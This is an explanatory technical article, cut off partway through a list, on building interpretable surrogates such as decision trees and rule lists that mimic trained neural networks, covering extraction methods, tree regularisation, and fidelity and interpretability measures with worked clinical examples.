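# Extracting rules and interpretable surrogate models from deep networks

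## What a surrogate model is and how it is judged

A deep neural network reaches a prediction through thousands or millions of arithmetic steps, too many for a person to follow. A surrogate model is a simpler model, such as a small decision tree or a short list of rules, fitted to reproduce the predictions of that network, which is called the target network. If the surrogate matches them closely, a person can read it and learn something about how the target network behaves. Researchers call this work extraction when it starts after the network has been trained. The idea goes back to at least 1988. *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, a mid-1990s paper by Craven and Shavlik, cites an attempt from that year on a network for medical diagnosis.

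In a hypothetical example, a hospital has a network that takes two features of each new patient, age and respiratory rate (breaths per minute), and returns a probability that the patient will die in hospital. A probability above one half counts as a prediction of high risk.

### The networks

The hospital's network is a feed-forward network, the simplest kind, in which numbers pass in one direction from input to output. It has one layer of 20 hidden units. Each unit multiplies age and respiratory rate by a weight each, adds the results and a constant, and applies a fixed nonlinear function to the sum. The output unit computes a weighted sum of the 20 hidden units' outputs, adds a constant, and converts the total to a number between 0 and 1. The network therefore has 81 adjustable weights and constants, and a deep network has more because it stacks many such layers. Training repeatedly adjusts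 all of these numbers in small steps to reduce a loss, which is a measure of error on examples with known outcomes.

Hospital data often arrive as a sequence, for instance one set of measurements per hour. A recurrent network reads a sequence one step at a time and carries along a hidden state, a list of numbers that summarises the steps so far. At step t it computes the new state hₜ from the current input xₜ and the previous state hₜ₋₁, and it makes its prediction from hₜ. One common design is the gated recurrent unit (GRU), which works out a candidate state cₜ and blends it with the old state, entry by entry:

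hₜ = (1 − zₜ) hₜ₋₁ + zₜ cₜ

Here zₜ is the "update gate", a set of numbers between 0 and 1 that the network computes from the current input and the previous state. Where the gate is near 0, the old state passes through almost unchanged, and where it is near 1, the candidate replaces almost all of it. A "reset gate" controls how much of the old state goes into the candidate. The long short-term memory network (LSTM) is an older, more elaborate design that is also meant to retain information over many steps. *Beyond Sparsity* (Wu, Hughes and colleagues, 2017) uses GRUs in its experiments because they are simpler than LSTMs.

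### The simple models

A decision tree is a branching series of yes-or-no questions. This one has three decision nodes and mimics the hospital's network:

```
respiratory rate <= 24?
|-- no:  HIGH RISK
|-- yes: age <= 80?
         |-- yes: LOW RISK
         |-- no:  respiratory rate <= 18?
                  |-- yes: LOW RISK
                  |-- no:  HIGH RISK
```

A patient aged 85 with a respiratory rate of 20 passes through all three nodes and ends at a leaf marked high risk. Each path from the top of a tree to a leaf is also an if-then rule (Guidotti, Monreale and colleagues, 2018, *A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models*). This patient's rule is that if the respiratory rate is above 18 but at most 24, and the age is over 80, then the risk is high. A rule list puts such rules in a fixed order, and the first one whose conditions hold gives the prediction.

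The standard algorithm for growing a tree is CART (classification and regression trees). At each node it tries every feature and every threshold and keeps the split that leaves the two groups as pure as possible. *Decision Trees*, a page in the manual of the Python library scikit-learn, gives several measures of impurity. A common one is the Gini impurity, the sum of pₖ(1 − pₖ) over the classes, where pₖ is the share of the group that belongs to class k. It is zero when the whole group belongs to one class.

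Suppose the network labels 30 of 100 past patients high-risk and the other 70 low-risk. The Gini impurity is 0.3 × 0.7 + 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.42. A split at a respiratory rate of 24 puts 20 patients on one side, all of them high-risk, with an impurity of 0. The other side has 80 patients, 10 of them high-risk, with an impurity of about 0.22. Weighted by group size, the impurity falls to 0.175. CART then splits each group in the same way, stopping when a group is pure or too small, or when the tree reaches a depth limit. Pruning can then remove branches that add too little.

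The tree is a surrogate only because the labels in this calculation are the network's predictions rather than the patients' actual outcomes. The same algorithm run on actual outcomes would give an ordinary standalone tree.

CART is greedy and never revises a split, so it can miss a smaller or better tree. Vidal and Ferry (2026), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*, cite several studies in which a search for the best possible tree improved accuracy on new data by a few percentage points. A surrogate tree may therefore be large because the network is complicated, or just because the search missed a smaller one.

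The hidden Markov model (HMM) is a common simple model for sequences. It has a small set of hidden states. Transition probabilities govern the moves from one state to the next, and emission probabilities govern what each state produces. In a toy example from *Hidden Markov Models* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), the states are hot and cold days, and the only evidence is a diary of how many ice creams a man ate. A hot day follows a hot day with probability 0.6 and follows a cold day with probability 0.5. The man eats three ice creams with probability 0.4 on a hot day and 0.1 on a cold day.

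The model is simple because it assumes that the next state depends only on the current state, and that each observation depends only on the state that produced it. The probability that the weather runs hot, hot, cold and the diary records 3, 1, 3 ice creams is therefore 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.4 for the weather (0.8 is the chance that the first day is hot) times 0.4 × 0.2 × 0.1 for the ice creams, or about 0.0015. Adding up the same product for all eight possible weather sequences gives the total probability of that diary, about 0.029. The whole model can be printed as two small tables, whereas the hidden state of a recurrent network is a list of real numbers with no obvious meaning.

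### Fidelity, accuracy and AUC

When the hospital's network and the three-node tree are run on 100 new patients, they make the same prediction for 94 of them, so the tree's fidelity is 94%. Accuracy is the share of patients for whom a model predicts what actually happened. If the network is right about 85 patients and the tree about 83, then both are right about 81 of the 94 patients they agree on and wrong about the other 13. Those 13 shared mistakes count toward the tree's fidelity, as they should, because the tree's job is to copy the network, errors included. Guidotti and colleagues describe fidelity as an ordinary accuracy score with the network's output in place of the true label. Fidelity has its critics, and one weakness is that it depends on which 100 patients are in the test.

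Accuracy can also be misleading when one outcome is rare. If only 5% of patients die, a model that predicts survival for everybody is 95% accurate. Many clinical papers therefore report the AUC, the area under the ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve. It equals the chance that a random patient who died has a higher risk score than a random patient who survived, with ties counting half. If two patients who died had scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and three survivors had 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, then five of the six pairs are in the right order and the AUC is 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Small trees are at some disadvantage on this measure because all patients in the same leaf get the same score. The hospital's tree has only four leaves, so it can give at most four different scores.

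### Simulability

None of these numbers measures whether a person can follow the model. The usual reference for that is *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016). Its definition of "simulatability" (also written "simulability") requires that a person be able to take the input and the model's parameters and "in reasonable time step through every calculation required to produce a prediction". The hospital's tree easily meets this requirement, with three comparisons at most. The network, though tiny, needs 60 multiplications and 21 nonlinear functions for a single patient.

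However, Lipton points out that a deep tree or an unwieldy rule list can be harder to follow than a compact neural network. A tree's total size can also differ from the work needed to follow one prediction, since a tree may have thousands of nodes while any one patient passes through a dozen. Wu and colleagues measure this work by the average path length (APL), which is the mean number of decision nodes that an input passes through. Of the hospital's 100 past patients, 20 pass through one node, 60 through two and 20 through three, which gives an APL of 2. They prefer APL to the total number of nodes because a good tree may need a long branch for a few odd cases, and the total would penalise it for that.

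Either count is a proxy for human effort, and in 2018 researchers mostly assumed the link. Guidotti and colleagues found no work in their survey that had run experiments on how long people need to understand an explanation.

Much of the urgency of this question came from medicine. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a pneumonia project from the mid-1990s in which neural networks predicted death with an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression (a weighted sum of the features turned into a probability). The researchers still judged the networks too risky to use on patients. A rule-learning program had found in the data that patients with asthma were less likely to die from pneumonia, which was true only because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care. The researchers assumed that the networks had learned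 the same pattern, and they had no way to know what else the networks had learned.

### The general problem

Most methods for fitting a surrogate solve some version of one problem. Let f be the target network, G a class of simple models such as decision trees, and x₁ to xₙ a set of inputs. Choose the model g in G that minimises

(share of the n inputs on which g(xᵢ) ≠ f(xᵢ)) + λ R(g)

where R(g) is a measure of the complexity of g, and λ sets how much complexity costs. Vidal and Ferry give the problem in this form, with room for other measures of disagreement.

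The three-node tree disagrees with the network on 3 of the hospital's 100 past patients. A tree with only the top question disagrees on 10, and a tree with 15 nodes on none. Let R be the number of decision nodes. At λ = 0.01, the objective for these trees is 0.06, 0.11 and 0.15, in that order, so the three-node tree is best. At λ = 0.05, the values are 0.18, 0.15 and 0.75, so the single-question tree is best. At λ = 0, the 15-node tree is best. The right λ can't be derived mathematically because it depends on who has to read the tree and how long they have.

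The sum runs over a finite set of inputs, so g may match f on every one of them and still differ elsewhere. Vidal and Ferry separate such surrogates from "faithful" ones, which match the original model on every possible input. Exact matching is possible for some kinds of model. For example, one algorithm they describe compiles a random forest (a large collection of trees that vote) into the smallest single tree with identical predictions. But even checking whether a given tree is equivalent to a given forest is NP-hard, meaning no known method is fast in all cases. The common surrogates for neural networks are built only to agree with the network on a sample of inputs.

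### How the methods differ

Extraction methods leave the trained network f fixed and change only the surrogate g. TREPAN, Craven and Shavlik's tree-growing algorithm, works this way. If the network needs a tree with 500 nodes, the researcher can accept a tree that large or accept lower fidelity. The alternative is to train the network so that a simple model will fit it. The tree regularisation of Wu and colleagues adds to the training loss a penalty on the average path length (APL) of the tree that mimics the network. They reason that deep networks often have many solutions of similar accuracy, and some of these may be much easier to copy than others.

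Methods also differ in how much of the network they use. A black-box method needs only inputs and outputs. TREPAN, for example, feeds inputs to the network, including made-up ones, and records the predicted class, so it would work equally well on other kinds of model. Some methods instead use the network's internals, such as its weights or hidden state. This can reveal structure that is hard to find from inputs and outputs alone, but it limits the method to one kind of network and often requires extra assumptions. According to Craven and Shavlik, several early algorithms assumed that each hidden unit behaves almost like an on-off switch.

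Surrogates also differ in the range of inputs they have to cover. The hospital's tree is a global surrogate, meant for every patient. LIME, introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), is at the other extreme and explains a single prediction. It makes many altered copies of that one input, runs them through the original model, and fits a small linear model to the results, giving the closest copies the most weight. Such a linear model may be right about one 85-year-old patient and useless for a 40-year-old. A regional surrogate covers part of the range, such as one tree for patients in intensive care and another for those on the general ward. The wider the range, the harder it is to keep the surrogate both small and close to the network, and Ribeiro and colleagues gave that difficulty as a reason to settle for local explanations.

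## Extracting trees and rules from a trained feed-forward network

"Pedagogical" extraction methods treat the network as a black box, while "decompositional" methods use its weights or hidden units. The decompositional approach is easiest to understand by looking at a single hidden unit.

### Rules from the weights

In the early networks, a hidden unit typically outputs a number near 1 if the weighted sum of its inputs is well above a threshold, called the bias, and near 0 if it is well below. Towell and Shavlik (1993), in *Extracting Refined Rules from Knowledge-Based Neural Networks*, assume that every unit in the trained network is near one of these extremes. Each unit can then be treated as either on or off, and the task is to find which combinations of inputs turn it on.

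The obvious method lists every set of inputs whose weights add up to more than the bias. However, the number of sets doubles with each extra input, so a unit with 20 inputs already has about a million. Even with a capped search, this method gave Towell and Shavlik 322 rules with 1,582 conditions on one DNA problem. Many of those rules were variations on one pattern, "at least M of these N conditions hold", so they wrote an algorithm that looks for the pattern directly. It has six steps:

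1. Group each unit's incoming weights by similar size.
2. Replace every weight by the average of its group.
3. Drop the groups that can't affect whether the unit is on, or that never matter for a training example.
4. Retrain the biases while holding the weights fixed.
5. Write each unit as a rule that compares a weighted count of true conditions with the bias.
6. Simplify to M-of-N form where possible.

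In their example, a unit has seven incoming links, four with an average weight of 1.1 and three with an average of 6.1. If the bias is 11, one large link plus all four small ones gives 10.5, which is too little to activate the unit, while two large links alone give 12.2, which is enough. The small links therefore never matter, and the rule is that at least two of the three large links must be active.

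The same steps work on a whole network. Suppose the hospital has a second, smaller network with four yes-no inputs and two hidden units:

| | Over 80 | Fast breathing | Low blood pressure | Fever | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden unit 1 | 3.9 | 4.1 | 4.0 | 0.2 | 6 |
| Hidden unit 2 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 5.1 | 4.9 | 7 |

The output unit has weights of 6.0 and 6.2 on the two hidden units and a bias of 3, so either hidden unit is enough to turn it on. In hidden unit 1, three weights average 4.0 and the weight on fever is negligible. One condition gives 4 and two give 8, so with a bias of 6 the rule is "at least two of over 80, fast breathing and low blood pressure". In hidden unit 2, two weights average 5.0 and the bias is 7, so the unit turns on only with both low blood pressure and fever. Together, the rules predict high risk if at least two of the first three conditions hold, or if the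 patient has both low blood pressure and fever.

Only 16 different patients are possible here, and the rules agree with the network on all of them (9 high-risk, 7 low-risk). Without the M-of-N form, the same surrogate would need four separate "and" rules.

Real networks are rarely this tidy. Towell and Shavlik made theirs tidier by building each network from existing biological rules and then training it, so that the hidden units started with a known meaning. They tested the method on two DNA tasks, recognising promoters (the sites that start the expression of a gene) and recognising splice junctions (the boundaries of the stretches that a cell cuts out before making a protein). On new sequences, the extracted rules were about as accurate as the networks. Fidelity was 99% for promoters and 93% for splice junctions, but it was measured on training examples, which makes the rules look better.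 When the network was wrong, the rules made the same prediction only 10% of the time for promoters and 31% for splice junctions. The rules therefore failed to reproduce most of the network's mistakes, which are often what a person inspecting a network wants to find.

### Joining rules across many layers

In a deep network, most units take their inputs from other hidden units, so rules for those units contain nothing a person can recognise. *DeepRED* (Zilke, Loza Mencía and Janssen, 2016) deals with this by working backwards from the output. For each class, it grows a decision tree that predicts the network's output from the activations (output values) of the last hidden layer. A rule from this tree might be "if h₂ > 0.5 and h₁ ≤ 0.6, then class 1". For each condition, such as h₂ > 0.5, it then grows a new tree that predicts from the layer below whether the condition holds, and it repeats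 this down to the inputs. Finally, it substitutes the rules into one another, layer by layer, and deletes rules whose conditions contradict each other.

The substitution rapidly increases the number of rules. Suppose a rule has three conditions, and the layer below has four alternative rules for each. Every combination is a separate way to satisfy the original rule, so substitution produces 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 rules. If each of those had only three conditions, repeating the substitution for one more layer would produce 4,096.

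Espinosa Zarlenga, Shams and Jamnik (2021), in *Efficient Decompositional Rule Extraction for Deep Neural Networks*, avoid this multiplication of rules with an algorithm called ECLAIRE. It treats each hidden layer separately and grows a tree that predicts the network's output from that layer's activations. For each rule in that tree, it then grows one tree that predicts from the inputs whether all the rule's conditions hold. If this second tree gives four rules, an original rule with three conditions becomes four rules rather than 64. ECLAIRE pools the rules from all layers and makes its prediction by a vote among them. For d hidden layers, N training examples and at most m units in a layer, the running time grows no faster than d × N³ × m, whereas DeepRED's is exponential.

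They compared ECLAIRE with an improved version of DeepRED on six tasks. They also included a simple pedagogical baseline, a standard tree algorithm trained on the network's predictions and converted to rules. Each cell gives fidelity on test data and the average number of rules:

| Task | DeepRED | ECLAIRE | Black-box tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| XOR (artificial) | 88.1%, 9,150 | 91.4%, 87 | 53.0%, 1 |
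| Breast cancer, receptor type | 92.3%, 4,141 | 94.7%, 48 | 93.0%, 22 |
| Breast cancer, tissue type | 89.3%, 599 | 89.4%, 30 | 89.3%, 13 |
| MAGIC (particle physics) | 81.0%, 5,143 | 87.4%, 396 | 85.4%, 58 |
| MiniBooNE (particle physics) | 86.4%, 263 | 94.6%, 1,485 | 94.1%, 151 |
| Letter recognition | 4.1%, 16,203 | 55.7%, 1,219 | 60.3%, 468 |

ECLAIRE clearly improves on DeepRED, but the last column leaves it unclear what the hidden layers contribute on real data. In the XOR task, the class depends on whether exactly one of two features is above one half, and the other eight features are noise. No single split makes the groups any purer, so a greedy tree has no basis for choosing its first split. Using the hidden layers avoids this problem. On the breast cancer and physics tasks, ECLAIRE gains at most two percentage points of fidelity over the plain tree and needs two to ten times as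 many rules. On letter recognition it does worse than the plain tree unless the raw inputs are treated as an extra layer, which raises fidelity to 64.7% but produces 1,842 voting rules, too many to follow by hand.

Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues roughly halved the number of rules by discarding half of the training examples before extraction, and fidelity fell by no more than half a point.

### Rules over neuron activations

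Feature-Guided Analysis also avoids the explosion, by leaving the rules in terms of neurons. It takes a property that a person can recognise in an image, such as "contains a circle", and grows a tree that predicts from neuron activations whether the property is present. A rule might be "if neuron 15 in layer 2 is at most 0.68 and neuron 9 is at most 0.34, the property is present". The method keeps only leaves with no exceptions in the training data, and for each property it picks the leaf that covers the most images.

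Formica, Gregis and colleagues (2025), in *Feature-Guided Analysis of Neural Networks*, replicated this work with new code and new data because the original code and one of the datasets were not public. Their main test used a network for handwritten digits (MNIST) and one for microscope images of three types of lymphoma. They measured precision, the share of images satisfying a rule that have the property, and recall, the share of images with the property that satisfy the rule.

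| Network | Precision | Recall | Conditions per rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits (replication) | 99.6% | 60.3% | 23.4 |
| Lymphoma (replication) | 99.4% | 46.1% | 14.0 |
| Runway images (original study) | 76.7% | 61.9% | 3.5 |
| Driving images (original study) | 74.3% | 32.1% | 18.1 |

There are two reasons to discount the rules' high precision. For six of the ten digits, the rule's first condition is that the network's output score for that digit is high, so the rule mostly restates the prediction. For lymphoma, Formica and colleagues kept only image patches that an existing network had classified with a score above 95%, which removed the hard cases before the test.

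Recall also varies from one trained network to another. On digits, it averaged 60% for one network and 82% for another trained on the same task. On lymphoma, it ranged from 67% to 90% when one architecture was retrained on different parts of the data. A rule that covers half of the cases can still be useful as a warning or for sorting data. But it is only a partial surrogate, and reading 23 conditions on numbered neurons tells a person little about which parts of the image mattered.

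### Querying the network

Pedagogical methods, unlike ordinary tree learning, have an unlimited supply of labelled examples. In ordinary tree learning, the data at each node run short as the tree gets deeper. If 10,000 patients split evenly at every node, only about 10 are left at each node after ten levels, so the choice of the next split depends largely on chance.

Craven and Shavlik's TREPAN algorithm requires at least 1,000 examples at a node before it chooses a split. If too few training examples reach the node, it generates the rest by drawing a random value for each feature from that feature's distribution in the training data, subject to the conditions on the path to the node, and labels them with the network. In the hospital's three-node tree from earlier, the bottom node would get invented patients who are over 80 and have a respiratory rate of at most 24. Because the algorithm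 draws each feature separately, it ignores correlations between features. Some invented patients will therefore have combinations of values that no real patient has, and the tree may use up nodes copying the network's behavior on them.

TREPAN also grows the tree in an unusual order. It always expands the node with the highest value of

reach × (1 − fidelity)

where reach is the estimated share of inputs that arrive at the node, and fidelity covers only those inputs. A node that 40% of inputs reach with a fidelity of 0.9 scores 0.04. A node that 10% reach with a fidelity of 0.5 scores 0.05 and goes first. This matters when the tree has a size limit, because the nodes then go where they remove the most disagreement.

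The splits take the M-of-N form. The algorithm starts from the best single condition and adds others one at a time, either leaving M unchanged or raising it by one. A greedy tree with one condition per node needs six nodes to match the small network with four yes-no inputs, while a tree with M-of-N conditions needs two.

A node becomes a leaf when the algorithm is confident that nearly all inputs reaching it belong to one class. In the experiments "nearly all" meant 95%, the allowed chance of error was 5%, and TREPAN kept drawing samples until it could tell. Craven and Shavlik also capped the tree at 15 internal nodes. They tested it on four tasks, using networks with at most one hidden layer, and compared it with C4.5, a standard algorithm that learns a tree from the original labels:

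| Task | Network accuracy | TREPAN accuracy | C4.5 accuracy | TREPAN fidelity | Nodes (TREPAN / C4.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 84.5% | 81.8% | 71.0% | 94.1% | 11.8 / 17.5 |
| Promoters | 90.6% | 87.6% | 84.4% | 85.7% | 9.2 / 11.2 |
| Protein-coding DNA | 94.1% | 91.4% | 90.3% | 92.4% | 10.0 / 155.0 |
| Congressional votes | 92.2% | 90.8% | 89.2% | 95.9% | 11.2 / 20.1 |

TREPAN's extracted trees were more accurate than the C4.5 trees on all four tasks, significantly so on all but promoters. So, at least for small trees, learning from a trained network can produce a more accurate tree than learning directly from the network's training data. Node counts understate the complexity of TREPAN's trees, because one M-of-N node can contain several conditions. Counted by conditions, its trees are larger than C4.5's on three of the tasks (for example, 23.8 against 11.2 on promoters)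 and much smaller on the fourth, protein-coding DNA (36 against 155). The promoter tree also matches the network's predictions less often than it matches the correct answers. Similarly, Towell and Shavlik's rules reproduced mistakes less reliably than correct answers.

Bastani, Kim and Bastani (2017), in *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction*, use the same basic idea, and their algorithm actively samples new points to avoid overfitting. The original model's labels have no noise, but a tree can still overfit when its splits are chosen from a small sample. Suppose the model labels 30% of all possible inputs at some node as high-risk. In a sample of 10 inputs, the observed share has a standard error of about 14 percentage points, so the split that looks best may well be an accident of the sample. With 1,000 inputs, the standard error is about 1.4 points.

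*Interpretability via Model Extraction* (2017) proves that, under mild assumptions, the extracted tree converges to the "exact greedy" tree as the number of samples grows. This is the tree that the greedy algorithm would build if it knew the value of every split exactly. The guarantee is useful but limited, because the exact greedy tree isn't necessarily the best tree of its size, and a small tree can be a poor copy of the model however many samples are used.

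Bastani and colleagues tested their algorithm on a random forest that predicts diabetes risk and on a controller that balances a pole on a cart. The extracted trees were substantially more accurate than several baselines, and in a user study they were at least as interpretable. The diabetes tree also revealed a causal problem in the random forest, and a physician confirmed it.

### Soft decision trees

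All of these trees make hard yes-no splits, which is why the algorithms choose them one at a time. Frosst and Hinton (2017), in *Distilling a Neural Network Into a Soft Decision Tree*, make the splits gradual so that gradient descent, the method that trains neural networks, can adjust the whole tree at once. At node i, an input x goes to the right with probability

pᵢ(x) = σ(β(x · wᵢ + bᵢ))

where wᵢ contains one weight for every input feature, bᵢ is a constant, and σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The factor β makes the decision sharper. If the sum in the inner brackets is 0.5, the input goes right with probability 0.62 when β is 1 and with probability 0.99 when β is 10. The probability of reaching a leaf is the product of the probabilities along its path. Each leaf stores a fixed distribution over the classes, and the tree's prediction comes from the most probable leaf.

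Training tends to get stuck with nodes that send almost everything to one side, so Frosst and Hinton add a penalty that pushes each node towards an even split. The penalty gets weaker further down the tree, where an uneven split is often right.

In one experiment on MNIST, a tree of depth 8 trained on the true labels reached 94.45% accuracy, compared with 99.21% for a neural network. Training the tree on a mixture of the true labels and the network's predicted probabilities, a form of distillation, raised its accuracy to 96.76%, closing about half of the gap. On a dataset of letters, distillation raised accuracy from 78.0% to 81.0%, closing only about a sixth of the gap to the teacher networks, which reached 95.9%.

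Frosst and Hinton intend the tree to replace the network in use, and they report its accuracy but not its fidelity to the network. Their results therefore show that the network helped to train a better tree, but don't measure how well the tree explains the network.

It is also debatable whether such a tree is readable. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, so a prediction that passes through 8 nodes involves 8 × 784 = 6,272 weights. Average path length doesn't reflect this, because it is 8 for an ordinary tree of the same depth too. The problem is somewhat less severe for images, because a node's weights can be displayed as a picture. For example, one node separates 3s from 8s by detecting the strokes that would close a 3 into an 8. But weights on a table of blood tests can't be displayed this way, and a node that combines 50 tests is not much easier to interpret than a hidden unit.

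Yang (2026), in *Improving the Intrinsic Interpretability of Differentiable Decision Trees through Euclidean Feature-Concentration Regularisation*, tries to fix this by adding a penalty to the training loss that pushes each node to rely on few features. Let ρⱼ be feature j's share of the total absolute weight at a node. The effective number of features is

1 / (ρ₁² + ρ₂² + … + ρ_d²)

for d features. It equals d when all shares are equal and 1 when one feature has all the weight. Shares of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 give about 1.5. The penalty rewards a high sum of squares, averaged over the nodes.

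| Dataset | Training | Effective features per node | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wine (13 features) | No penalty | 8.94 | 100.0% |
| Wine | L1 penalty | 5.23 | 100.0% |
| Wine | Concentration penalty | 1.54 | 93.9% |
| Digits (64 pixels) | No penalty | 45.28 | 92.3% |
| Digits | L1 penalty | 30.13 | 94.9% |
| Digits | Concentration penalty | 9.06 | 94.6% |

The L1 penalty, the usual way to encourage small weights, was much less effective at concentrating them. The loss of accuracy on Wine is less serious than it looks, since it amounts to about two wines in each test set from a dataset of only 178. The experiments were small, with five random seeds each and no human readers. Yang trained the trees on true labels rather than on a network's outputs, so it is still unknown whether a concentrated tree can copy a network well. The trees also blend all of their leaves to make a prediction, so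 a reader who follows the most probable path sees only part of the calculation.

### The size of an exact tree

The surrogates described so far are approximate, but a network built from rectified linear units (ReLUs) always has an exact equivalent tree. A ReLU outputs its input if that is positive, in which case the unit is "on", and zero otherwise. For a given combination of on and off units, the rest of the computation is multiplication and addition, so the total at the output unit is a weighted sum of the inputs. A tree can therefore test the units one by one, starting with the first layer, and store a weighted sum at each leaf. With n hidden units, the tree has up to 2ⁿ leaves, one for each possible combination.

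Often many combinations of on and off units can't occur. If the 20 hidden units in the hospital's original network are ReLUs and the only inputs are age and respiratory rate, each unit switches on or off along a straight line in a chart of the two inputs. Twenty lines cut the chart into at most 211 regions, so the exact tree needs at most 211 leaves, plus a final test at each leaf to decide between high and low risk. But with 20 or more inputs, all 1,048,576 combinations are possible.

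The tree's tests are also weighted sums of all the inputs, so they are as hard to read as the nodes of a soft tree. If each node tests only one feature, no finite tree can reproduce a slanted boundary exactly. *Equivalent and Compact Representations of Neural Network Controllers With Decision Trees* (2023) applies this kind of exact rewriting to networks that control machines. Such a tree may be useful for checking a controller by computer, but it does little to help a person understand it.

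*Programming by Rewards* (2020) describes the reverse translation, which turns any decision tree into a three-layer network with one first-layer unit for each decision node. Any network whose weights and activations meet the constraints of this construction is equivalent to some tree. Ordinary training doesn't enforce those constraints, so the result doesn't guarantee that a typical network has a small equivalent tree.

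Even when a small tree matches the network, finding it from inputs and outputs alone can be very slow, because learning decision trees is computationally hard in general. *Towards a theory of model distillation* (2024) gives a condition under which the network's internals make the search fast. Every path that starts at the top of the tree, including those that stop partway, defines a yes-no property of the input, such as "respiratory rate at most 24 and age over 80". If the network's hidden activations encode each of these properties linearly, meaning that some weighted sum of the activations gives the answer, an algorithm can find the tree in polynomial time. This is faster than the best known methods that learn trees from data or queries.

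Intuitively, an extractor no longer has to guess which combinations of conditions matter, because it can check whether a candidate path shows up in the activations. This justifies decompositional methods better than the ECLAIRE experiments do. But the assumption is strong, because a network may compute the same function as a small tree without going through the tree's intermediate steps, in which case the theorem doesn't apply.

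### The choice of features

A tree can also fail because its conditions test the wrong features. Thomas and Bani-Yaghoub (2026) demonstrate this in *On the Limits of Interpretable Machine Learning in Quintic Root Classification*, using a problem where the right answer is always known. They generated 40,000 polynomials of degree five and trained models to predict whether each has one, three or five real roots. They measured balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracy over the three classes, so guessing gives 33%.

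| Input features | Neural network | Decision tree |
|---|---|---|
| Raw coefficients | 84.3% | 59.9% |
| Raw coefficients plus sign changes | 89.9% | 84.2% |

The extra feature is the number of times the polynomial's value changes sign from one turning point to the next. Each change means that the polynomial has a root between those two points. With this feature, the tree gains 24 percentage points and almost matches the network, which does not use the feature.

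They then trained a network on 63 engineered features, including the sign changes, and fitted a tree to its predictions. The tree's fidelity was 98.9% and its balanced accuracy 84.6%. The sign-change feature accounted for 97.5% of the feature importance, and the best tree reduced to a one-line rule: no sign changes means one real root, one change means three, and two or more mean five. A tree trained on the true labels with the same 63 features reached only 68.2%, so the network's predictions were probably easier to learn from than the labels.

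The rule is short enough to check, and it is partly wrong. For example, a polynomial with real roots at 0, 1 and 2 and a low point just above zero near 4 has two sign changes but only three real roots, while the rule predicts five. Such an error would be very hard to find by looking at the network's weights.

The fidelity of 98.9% is less impressive because both the network and the tree received the decisive feature as an input. Thomas and Bani-Yaghoub never fitted a tree to the network trained on raw coefficients, which is the one worth extracting rules from. They suspect that it learned a smooth approximation rather than a rule, partly because similar networks did worse on coefficients larger than those in the training data. For polynomials of degree four, accuracy fell from 95.4% to 83.1% when the coefficients were up to ten times larger. But they did not examine the hidden units, so the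 network may still compute something like the sign-change count.

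## Training a network so that a small decision tree fits it

Unlike extraction, tree regularisation changes the network itself so that a small tree can copy it. Wu and colleagues introduced the method in 2017. A longer paper, *Optimizing for Interpretability in Deep Neural Networks with Tree Regularization* (Wu, Parbhoo and colleagues, 2021), added experiments and a list of limitations.

### The penalty

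Training minimises

Σₙ loss(yₙ, ŷₙ) + λ Ω(W)

where yₙ is the true label of example n, ŷₙ is the network's prediction, and W is the list of all the network's weights. Ω(W) is the average path length (APL) of a tree that mimics the network with those weights. The usual penalties have something simpler in that place. L1 uses the sum of the absolute weights, and L2 is based on their squares. Both keep the weights small, but neither has anything to do with trees.

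Computing Ω(W) takes four steps:

1. Run the network on a set of training inputs and round each predicted probability to yes or no.
2. Fit a tree to these labels with CART, requiring a minimum number of inputs in every leaf.
3. Prune the tree from the leaves upwards, removing a node whenever this lowers the squared error on held-out data.
4. Send every input down the tree, count the decision nodes it passes through, and take the average.

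One of the trees in the 2021 paper mimics a GRU trained on artificial data with 14 yes-no features, numbered 0 to 13:

```
feature 0 on?
|-- no:  NEGATIVE (2,546 inputs)
|-- yes: feature 3 on?
         |-- no:  NEGATIVE (1,744 inputs)
         |-- yes: feature 4 on?
                  |-- no:  POSITIVE (587 inputs)
                  |-- yes: NEGATIVE (123 inputs)
```

Of the 5,000 inputs, 2,546 stop after one decision, 1,744 after two and 710 after three. The APL is therefore (2,546 × 1 + 1,744 × 2 + 710 × 3) / 5,000, or about 1.63.

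That network had a regularisation strength of λ = 1,000. At λ = 1, the tree has nine decision nodes instead of three, and its APL is 2.96. The average path is less than twice as long because half of the inputs still stop at the first question. This is why Wu and colleagues prefer APL to node count.

In 2021, Wu and colleagues also tried penalizing the number of nodes in the tree, but on four standard datasets this did worse than the APL penalty. As λ rose, the networks jumped from accurate and complex to inaccurate and simple, with few solutions in between. Node count also varied more during training, so it was harder to predict, which the method needs to do.

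The penalty contains no term for disagreement between the tree and the network. It relies on the tree-fitting step to produce a close copy, but the minimum leaf size (25 inputs in the artificial task and 5,000 in a speech task) limits how close the copy can be. A low Ω(W) can therefore mean either that the network is simple or that the minimum leaf size kept the tree too small to match it, so fidelity has to be checked separately.

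### A gradient for the penalty

Gradient descent uses the slope of the loss with respect to each weight, but the slope of Ω(W) is zero almost everywhere and undefined where Ω(W) jumps. Suppose a small change in one weight moves a patient's predicted risk from 0.62 to 0.61. The patient's label is still "high risk", so the tree and its APL stay the same. If another small change moves a patient's predicted risk from 0.501 to 0.499, the label flips, and the tree may gain or lose a branch, which makes the APL jump.

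To get around this, Wu and colleagues train a second network, the path-length estimator, which takes the target network's weights as input and returns a guess at the APL. They fit it by minimising

Σⱼ (Ω(Wⱼ) − Ω̂(Wⱼ))² + ε‖ξ‖²

Here W₁ to W_J are weight vectors whose true APL is known, Ω̂ is the estimator's output, ξ holds the estimator's own weights, and ε is a small constant that discourages large values in ξ. Because the estimator is differentiable, the target network can be trained with λ Ω̂(W) in place of λ Ω(W).

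The difficulty is finding enough examples for the estimator. Each training step of the target network yields only one weight vector, with thousands of entries. Wu and colleagues used four remedies:

- They generated random weight vectors and computed the true APL of each.
- They trained several unregularised networks from different random starting points and added those weights to the examples.
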